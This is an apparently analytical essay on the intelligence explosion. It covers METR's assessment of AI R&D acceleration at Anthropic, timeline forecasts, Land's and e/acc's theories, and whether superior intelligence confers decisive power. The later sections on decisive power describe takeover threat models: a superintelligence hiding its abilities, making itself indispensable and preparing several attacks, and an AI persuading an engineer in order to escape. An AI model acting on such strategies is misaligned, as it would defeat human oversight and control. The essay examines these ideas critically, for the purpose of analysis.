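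The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks its unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters because a feedback loop should keep raising the pace, while one unusually good model need not. The most defensible reading is that Anthropic has sped up, though its pace may be well short of double what it was.

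METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but called the guess very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. There is precedent for a new method speeding up progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to models that reason before they answer.

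METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding progress back. This finding bears directly on the objection about scarce chips, but nobody outside can check it because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

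Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the case. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

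METR's record gives some reason for that trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on an earlier model. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic's own account had been more cautious than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a total above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

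The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest rate of progress the company had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

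### What a doubling would imply

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithms must improve to produce that doubling. A model's ability depends on training compute and on algorithms that make better use of it. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this range to between two and three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

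Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, making progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required labour speedup today may be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The two figures are strikingly close, but this is weak confirmation because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up, as METR's earlier research showed.

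Both sides can cite Cotra's calculation. If ten times as much research labour only doubles the pace of progress, scarce compute and harder ideas are already offsetting most of the benefit, as sceptics of an explosion would predict. But a doubling despite those obstacles suggests that they slow the feedback loop without stopping it.

METR's result doesn't establish the value of r. Even if r is below 1, progress could speed up after AI joins the research, then slow as good ideas become scarce. An explosion requires the multiple to keep rising, from two to three to five, while the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within about a year, but it assumes that the acceleration compounds and that returns hold up.

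### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known forecast of a fast explosion, *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but each had a somewhat later median estimate.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the intelligence explosion would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026),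 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed their dates.

METR's assessment then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts substantially in five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

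The forecasters start from METR's two main numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. *AI 2027* placed that speedup five months later. The forecasters then used several methods to project when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
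| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up in labour that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's earlier model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The earliest date deserves the least weight. Three months before, the most aggressive version of that model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. When a model assigns such a low probability to what then happens, the model itself may be wrong, and selecting its most extreme runs doesn't correct it. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. The model also predicted slower progress when they required it to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

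The other dates are close together, but they rely on much the same evidence: one company's benchmarks, its staff's self-reports, and METR's guess about AI's share. The assessment is also in tension with the group's earlier grading. Measured capabilities in July were still well behind the scenario, while the estimated acceleration in November was ahead of it. Either a sudden change in pace or an overestimate by METR could explain the difference. The assessment is a good reason to move forecasts earlier, but weak evidence for a particular year.

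### Who expects an explosion, and how fast

Risk advocates mostly expect the loop to be fast, and fear it for that reason. The AI Futures Project doesn't think companies are on track to align a superhuman researcher, and wants an industry-wide pause before anyone uses one to build its successor. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher long known for expecting a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Some people who share the worry still doubt that the loop will be so fast. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and the LessWrong commenters who hoped for a gap of several years were counting on a slower loop.

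Dario Amodei is harder to classify. In September he said recent advances came mainly from AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and warned that this ability could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He called on the industry to slow down while his own company, Anthropic, was moving twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate.

Accelerationists seldom say how quickly they expect AI to improve, and the feedback loops that interest Land, Andreessen and the e/acc founders involve markets at least as much as research laboratories. Kurzweil's prediction of smooth growth fits this outlook better than Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden jump, because smooth growth has no obvious point at which to stop.

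Some people who want AI built quickly expect no software explosion. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates of r, later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They expect AI to transform the economy through broad automation and much more hardware.

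## Is the intelligence explosion already under way in capitalism or in nature?

Nick Land and the founders of e/acc think the feedback loop started long before anyone built an AI laboratory. Land places it in capitalism, starting in about 1500. The e/acc founders trace it further back, to the physics that produced life. If either account is right, the work at Anthropic and OpenAI is a late stage of the same process, and slowing down a few companies might not stop it.

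### Capital as an artificial intelligence

Land's vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback. Negative feedback keeps a system steady, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum becomes a howl. Land thinks capitalism is fundamentally positive feedback. In *Teleoplexy*, his essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), he gives central banking and the balance of power between states as examples of negative feedback. He reasons that because explosions are dangerous, a civilisation that lives off one will spend much of its political effort on controlling it through what people call regulation.

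The explosion is in the accumulation of capital. Someone who spends a day making a net instead of fishing catches nothing that day but catches more every day after, and may soon be able to afford a boat. An economy that keeps putting resources into better equipment grows richer and also gets better at making equipment. Land considers commerce and technology so entangled in this process that he treats them as one thing, techno-capital. People first wanted the equipment for what it produced, but in Land's account production now exists to pay for more production.

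Land calls the process intelligent because of how prices work. A price sums up what many people know about how scarce and useful something is, and investment follows prices without anyone overseeing the whole. Financial markets also put a value on things that don't exist yet. Investors in AI, for instance, pay for data centres partly because they expect AGI, and their money makes AGI more likely. Land expects prices to direct more and more capital into machines that copy and improve themselves, until the market itself becomes an intelligence explosion. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital, cites an interview in which he says that capitalism and AI are the same process.

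Land describes a singularity that has been under way for centuries, whereas Vinge predicted a future one. *Meltdown* (1994) begins with the Earth already "captured by a technocapital singularity", which started when Renaissance calculation and ocean trade began to reinforce each other. In Land's account, this process produces AI before any laboratory does. He regards capitalism's remaining human features as signs of immaturity and writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

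One reader of *Capitalism as Singularity*, a post by vincentl3, who wrote a book on Land, agrees with nearly all of this but asks why it should be called intelligence. People try things and keep what works, much as surviving organisms pass on their genes, and blind repetition can achieve a lot without any understanding. This is a serious problem for Land, because if trial and error counts as intelligence, then evolution was an intelligence explosion too, and we can no longer infer much from the word about what a superintelligence in a data centre would be like.

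Land's 2017 essay adds an argument about politics. Thinking takes time, and people assume they will always have as much of it as before. If events speed up while parliaments don't, each decision lags further behind the events it addresses. For example, METR's time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a law that took 18 months to pass would apply to agents with a horizon about 70 times as long as when drafting began. Land concludes that once the public starts to discuss acceleration, it is probably too late to choose. That goes further than the argument supports, because governments can make rules in advance, as many did for human cloning.

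### Has the economy run away?

*Meltdown* contains one checkable curve, a list of ten dates at which the process passes a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continued, infinitely many further thresholds would fall before 2012. (This pattern corresponds to an r of 2 in the previous section's returns model.) Land calls the curve "logistic", which in mathematics means growth that levels off, but his thresholds arrive faster and faster. He doesn't say what happens at each one, so the list is closer to poetry than to a forecast, but 2012 passed without a singularity. He did better with another prediction from the mid-1990s, which Tuomas also reports, that artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence within a few decades.

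Economic growth is a fairer test. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, and 4.9% between 1950 and 1973. At those rates it doubles in about 217, 33 and 14 years. Up to that point the record looks much like Land's loop. But growth then fell to about 3% and has stayed near that rate, so output now takes more than 20 years to double. An economy that grows by 3% every year still feeds on itself, as savings do at compound interest, but it isn't accelerating in the sense Land needs. Patricia Reed, another contributor to the anthology, compares contemporary capitalism to a fairground ride that spins its passengers without taking them anywhere.

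A common explanation for the slowdown is that the feedback loop depended on population growth. Richer societies could feed more children, who became workers and inventors and made society richer still. Then families became smaller, and world population growth has been falling since about 1970. This counts against Land's picture of capital as a process that merely uses humanity as a host, because for most of its history the acceleration depended on human births. The acceleration could resume if machines can replace workers and inventors, because the economy could then add machines as fast as factories can build them. The founders of Mechanize hope for something close to this. If this explanation is right, Land described a runaway process that had stalled by the time he wrote, and that AI might restart.

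Land's work offers two possible explanations for the lack of faster growth. In *Teleoplexy* he warns that statistics can miss the growth of capital. A family that buys a computer or a 3D printer has acquired productive equipment, but economists may record it as consumption. roselyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes an early book in which Land writes that capitalism has never existed in full, because politics has always restrained it. Either point could be true, but a defender could use them together to explain away almost any growth figures. By 2017 Land was arguing that anything able to keep society accelerating must be capital, which makes the theory true by definition. He had set a better standard in *Teleoplexy*, writing that accelerationism must eventually measure its subject "or disintegrate trying". Half a century without faster growth is a poor result by that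 standard.

Even a real runaway process might not last. Tuomas objects that Land overlooks the climate crisis, and that growth can destroy the conditions it depends on before it reaches any singularity.

### From heat to capitalism

The e/acc founders kept Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they gave it a foundation in physics and a much more cheerful purpose. They want the process to spread civilisation and consciousness through the universe, and they ask people to help. Their argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, and entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* proceed in six steps:

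1. When an outside source drives energy through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is matter of this kind. It replicates because more copies capture more energy.
3. Intelligence does the same job faster, by finding useful patterns within a lifetime instead of over many generations.
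4. Companies and states are larger organisms. Capitalism moves resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence as well.
5. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The founders support the fourth step with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They infer that a society should allow many competing experiments and that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. They add that no central authority can predict a chaotic society well enough to steer it.

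This case for markets does not depend on thermodynamics, and it is the most persuasive part of the document. But trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. When a company fails, its competitors carry on and learn from it. Risk advocates think of superintelligence as an experiment whose failure would kill everyone, and variety offers no protection against that.

### What thermodynamics favours

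The first step starts from a sound result. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) sets out the equation behind England's work. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T,

P(A→B) / P(B→A) = e^(Q/kT)

P(A→B) is the chance that the system goes from state A to state B, and P(B→A) is the chance that it retraces its path with every motion reversed. Q is the heat the change releases, and k is a constant of nature. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This is why a bouncing ball comes to rest and never starts bouncing again by itself.

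The equation compares a change with its own reversal, whereas e/acc needs a comparison between two possible futures, B and C. Dividing one version of the equation by the other gives

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × e^((Q_B − Q_C)/kT)

The e/acc argument relies on the final factor, which favours the future that releases more heat. But the factor in square brackets can outweigh it. Suppose that B releases 5 kT more heat than C, which makes the final factor 148, but that B is 1,000 times less likely than C to retrace its path. Then B is only about a seventh as likely as C. The bracketed factor tends to count against complex structures, because a structure that takes many steps to build also takes many steps to undo. For anything as large as a bacterium, both factors become astronomical, and we can't tell from the equation alone which will outweigh the other.

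*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it can support e/acc. In the full version, dissipation is only one of four terms, and nobody could realistically calculate the others for a whole planet. The Earth turns sunlight into heat and radiates it into space at about the same rate whether or not anything lives there. Mercury, which is smaller but closer to the Sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in total and has no life. The theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, since England assumes an outside source of energy and the universe has none that we know of. Life is also not a particularly good way to produce entropy. Black holes hold far more of it than all the stars, and throwing matter into a black hole would produce more than building a civilisation.

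The step from life to intelligence has some independent support. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) argues that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to become better at predicting its surroundings. It relies on a known result that the information a system stores but can't use for prediction is at most proportional to the energy it wastes, so a system that wastes little energy must store little useless information. This links prediction to wasting less energy, whereas the e/acc founders link intelligence to turning more energy into entropy. A civilisation could do both by wasting less on each task while taking on many more tasks, but the result doesn't imply that it will.

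### From favoured to good

Even if physics did favour larger and smarter civilisations, the sixth step wouldn't follow, because a fact about what tends to happen doesn't show that it is good. In a comment below the e/acc notes, a reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The LessWrong post makes the same objection. It also argues that the will of the universe can't be very strong if people can choose whether to follow it, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane has no choice about obeying gravity.

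The e/acc founders could reply that the tendency is statistical, so people can delay it but not indefinitely. That would explain why they campaign, but not why anyone should join them. They come closest to giving a reason in their notes, in a list of points against "AGI alarmists". They argue that a civilisation that tries to stand still is heading for catastrophe, and that humans wouldn't exist if earlier species had been able to prevent their own successors. They also expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones. The first point is an argument for joining them, but it relies on people already valuing the survival of civilisation, and the will of the universe adds nothing to it.

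Other physics-minded writers have taken this argument in another direction. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) compares four paths for humanity in thermodynamic terms and agrees that stagnation is eventually fatal. But it finds the accelerationist path fragile, because a civilisation that always runs close to its physical limits has no slack for a shock it has never met before, even if a superintelligence has calculated the safety margins.

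### Could anyone stop it?

The three versions of the explosion differ in what grows, in who might interfere, and in what would show them to be wrong.

| Version | What feeds on itself | Who could stop it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | AI research that AI carries out | The companies that do the research, and governments | Progress that slows while AI does more of the work |
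| Land | Investment and technology | Possibly a state, or a single dominant AI | Economic growth that stays level or falls |
| e/acc | The capture of energy by life, then by markets | Nobody permanently, though regulators can delay it | Hard to say, since the theory gives no rates or dates |

The laboratory version is the easiest to test and to stop, because it concerns a few organisations that use identifiable chips. Land's entry in the third column may surprise people who know him as a fatalist. In *Teleoplexy* he allows that governments, companies or intelligence agencies could change the course of the process, and that it might even end early in the name of a "friendly AI" or a singleton, meaning a single agency with power over everyone else.

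### Moloch

People can accept Land's description without sharing his attitude. In 1973 the French writer Jacques Camatte argued that capital had escaped human control, and concluded that people should abandon the world it had made. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, drew a third conclusion in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). His name for competition that nobody controls is Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, which he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Marx had already used the image in an 1862 manuscript, quoted in Historical Materialism, where capital at compound interest appears as a Moloch that demands the whole world.

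Alexander argues that where competition is fierce, anyone who sacrifices something valuable to gain an advantage does well, and the others must do the same or fail. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without the valuable thing. He imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation whose pursuit of profit serves human wants because it has to please customers and attract workers. If someone invents a better coffee-picking robot, the plantation no longer needs to please the workers. If machines outdo people at every job, most people will also have no wages to spend, and the economy can carry on without them. This is very nearly Land's account of capital shedding its human features.

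Alexander thinks people have been spared the worst of this because resources have been plentiful, bodies have limits, businesses and politicians have had to satisfy customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three, and doubts that coordination will keep up. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish. That may be true of people, but it is less reassuring about machines. Language Log's post *Moloch's bargain?* points to a 2025 study by Batu El and James Zou, who found that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for audiences.

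Alexander says that Land comes very close to the truth but misses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can serve almost any goal. Whatever wins the competition therefore may not be worth having. Land advises societies to comply with the laws of nature or perish. Alexander replies that compliance would only briefly delay their end, because the same competition will eliminate societies that comply as soon as something fitter appears.

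Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition for good. A human monarch couldn't do this because he would have generals and rivals to worry about. Alexander doesn't propose halting technology, since others would overtake any society that did. Land's *Teleoplexy* lists the outcome Alexander hopes for as a way for the process to fail, so the two agree that a single friendly AI could stop the runaway.

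## Does superior intelligence give decisive power?

The friendly AI that Scott Alexander hopes for could end competition only if it had more power than everyone who might oppose it. Risk advocates fear an unfriendly AI with the same power. Both ideas depend on three separate claims:

- Intelligence is useful for getting power.
- A large enough lead in intelligence beats any opposition.
- One system, or one group that commands it, would end up holding all the power.

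Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence is useful, and many people in the industry make stronger claims for it. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has described superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power". Risk advocates and the founders of e/acc mostly agree that much greater intelligence would prevail, but they disagree about whether there would be a single winner.

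### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger, but their survival now depends on what people do, because somewhat better brains let people build up technology over many generations. Humanity's fate might depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. The holder could use it to create a singleton, or single ruling agency. This could be a machine or a tyrant, but it could also be a democratic world government that nobody could challenge.

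Whether anyone gets such a lead depends partly on how fast AI improves. In past races for important technologies, the leader was typically a few months or a few years ahead. A lead of that size matters much more if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks rather than decades.

The earlier model, in which AI does all the research and r measures the returns to research, can quantify this. Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one starts half a time unit later.

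| r | Leader's ability as a multiple of its rival's, when the rival starts | The same, 1.4 time units later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | 1.26 |

The same head start grows into an overwhelming lead when returns are high, remains a constant multiple when growth is exponential, and shrinks when returns diminish. The model leaves out theft and imitation, which help the rival. Nobody knows what multiple would be decisive.

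Bostrom then asks whether the leader would use its advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. He thinks human governments hold back because they are cautious, divided and unsure how much they would lose by attempting conquest, and that an AI might have fewer of these reasons for restraint. If people controlled the AI, most of those reasons would still apply to them.

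### Winning by means nobody can foresee

A beginner who plays Stockfish, the leading chess program, can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares, who helped write MIRI's *The Problem*, think the same would be true of a conflict with a superintelligence. The document compares a superintelligence, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as we do, which amounts to almost 200 years of thinking every week. They would win for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one, whose general could not have prepared for drones because nobody then had the science to imagine them.

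This is a good answer to people who won't worry until someone describes exactly how an AI would win. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because whenever a critic rules out one method, a defender can say the AI would find another.

The chess comparison also leaves out humanity's initial advantage in resources. Both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and strong players can beat the best programs if the program starts without its queen. Humanity would start with the armies, the power stations and the chip factories. MIRI answers that the real world offers far more possible moves than chess. A superintelligence could also hide its abilities, make itself indispensable and prepare several attacks at once, only one of which would have to work.

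New technology needs physical tests as well as thought, and MIRI concedes that tests would slow a superintelligence down, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. MIRI expects a superintelligence to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are expensive. MIRI adds that it might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments faster than anything on a human scale.

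But the designers of space probes can simulate so much because physicists have already measured the forces involved, and much of biology is less well understood. Suppose that a tenth of the time it takes to develop a technology is spent waiting for physical processes that faster thinking can't shorten. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would then speed up development only about tenfold. The thousand years of progress between the two armies would take a century, instead of the roughly five weeks it would take without the waiting. A tenfold advantage could still win a war, but opponents would have years to notice it.

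MIRI also argues that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. When a LessWrong reader asked whether "very soon" could mean ten years, a defender of MIRI's argument agreed that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". The defender maintained only the weaker claim that skilled people are far below the best possible performance.

### Intelligence as the source of progress

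Marc Andreessen praises intelligence as highly as any risk advocate does. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argues that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, from health and income to raising children, and that human intelligence created the modern world. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress".

This supports the claim that intelligence is useful, but it is little evidence that a large lead is decisive. Studies of human intelligence compare people who live under the same laws and trade in the same markets, and even there the most intelligent people don't usually run the country. Andreessen comes closer to claiming that a lead is decisive when he writes about states. In his June essay, he says the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. He expects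 countries to gain power from AI, but he doesn't expect AI to seize power for itself.

The e/acc founders claim that higher intelligence captures more resources, and they don't limit this claim to people who own machines. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they expect many such intelligences to compete.

### Verdon and roon

In July 2026 Guillaume Verdon and an OpenAI employee well known on social media under the pseudonym roon argued about whether superior intelligence gives decisive power. "Physics tells us a singleton AI would be far from optimal," Verdon wrote. Roon replied that a better replicator could take nearly everything.

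Verdon's view is plausible if "optimal" means good at exploring and adapting over a very long time. A single agency may make the same mistake everywhere at once, while competitors make different ones. Physics also limits central control over large distances. This limit hardly matters on Earth, where a signal can reach the far side of the planet and return in under a seventh of a second. But a round trip to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than eight years, so a singleton that spread among the stars would have to let its distant parts act on their own.

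Verdon's argument is weak because it assumes that an outcome won't happen if it isn't optimal. A monopoly can be bad for an economy and still last for decades, because it only has to be stronger than its challengers. As the previous section explained, we can't use the thermodynamic theory behind e/acc to determine which of two complicated futures is more likely, so we can't use it to rule out an inefficient one.

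Roon's argument relies on the arithmetic of growth. Suppose two kinds of replicator compete for the same resources, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. If the faster kind starts with 1% of the total, it will have 99% after about 27 months. Even a small advantage eventually has this effect, but only if it lasts and both kinds need the same resources. Many species coexist because they eat different foods or live in different places.

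Competitors can also take nearly everything without forming a singleton. The biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals. Humans were roon's better replicator, but they remain divided into some 200 states that often fight one another. AI systems could likewise compete among themselves and together leave little for us. Verdon would then be right that no singleton had emerged, but that might help us as little as divisions among humans have helped wild mammals.

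AI systems might unite more easily than people, since they can be exact copies with the same goals. Whether such copies would cooperate is an open question that physics and calculations of replicator growth cannot settle.

### Dominance, extinction and replacement

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert views on what powerful AI will do into three doctrines. One co-author, Andrea Miotti, is from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to disarm everyone else easily. According to the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of it and probably die out. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will replace people in much of their work but leave states and markets recognisable.

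The dominance and extinction views are closer to each other than either is to the replacement view. Both camps expect similar progress and agree that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it, but they disagree over whether its builders will have solved the problem of control in time. Believers in dominance imagine drone swarms, defences that make nuclear deterrence useless, and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from striking back. They also expect the leader in automated AI research to pull further ahead, however small its lead. Pulling ahead in this way requires more than the exponential growth that the dominance doctrine is usually said to rely on, as the table of head starts shows. Anyone with a backdoor into the AI could use it to overthrow even a victorious country's government.

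| Position | Would a large lead be decisive? | Who would hold the power? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (extinction) | Yes | The AI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner (dominance) | Yes | The country or alliance that gets there first |
| Verdon and e/acc | Yes, over time | Many competing intelligences |
| Andreessen (mostly replacement) | To a large extent, between countries | The people and states that own the machines |

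The taxonomy has no natural place for e/acc, whose founders accept that machines may displace humanity but don't regard this as a catastrophe. Some leaders fit more than one doctrine. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei in their accounts of all three: for his hopes of a lead for the democracies, for his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe (which includes deliberate misuse), and for an essay in which AI cures most diseases without overturning the world order. One person can hold all these views by giving each outcome some probability, but the policies that follow from them conflict. A government that believes in dominance might threaten force to stop a rival's AI programme, and a rival that expects only replacement would see no reason for the threat.

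### How persuasive is AI?

Bostrom listed social manipulation and hacking among the abilities that could let an AI gain power, and researchers can now measure both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

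The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Many of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

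The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, the advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This looks less like hypnosis than like arguing with someone who knows a great deal and types very fast. But an AI in real use need not be limited to human typing speed.

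In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But the effects faded. Among people the team contacted again about ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

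Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment that came closer to daily life, in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation, held after eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, shifted it by 21 points, so even an AI that is very good at argument still has to get people to discuss the subject with it.

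*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar point about politics. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology, but Tadepalli finds no evidence that it has worked on a large scale outside studies. Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. Tests support his prediction, at least for written persuasion, but the strange outcomes he expected haven't appeared in elections.

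These results are more reassuring about elections than about a takeover. An election campaign has to persuade millions of people, most of whom aren't listening. To escape, an AI might need to persuade only one engineer with the right password, and it could talk to that person every day. An average over thousands of strangers doesn't show how the most susceptible person would respond. But giving 21 pence to a children's charity is a much smaller step than betraying an employer, and no experiment has shown that AI is good at persuading people to do anything like that.

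### Hacking and codebreaking

Hacking could give an AI access that nobody chose to grant. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

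A seven-month lead is real but short, and it is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the others can't undo. Anthropic used the time to help defenders, who can fix a flaw permanently once they know about it. An attacker with the same lead could have broken into many systems before anyone fixed them. The effect of the same technology on power therefore depended on who had it first and what they wanted.

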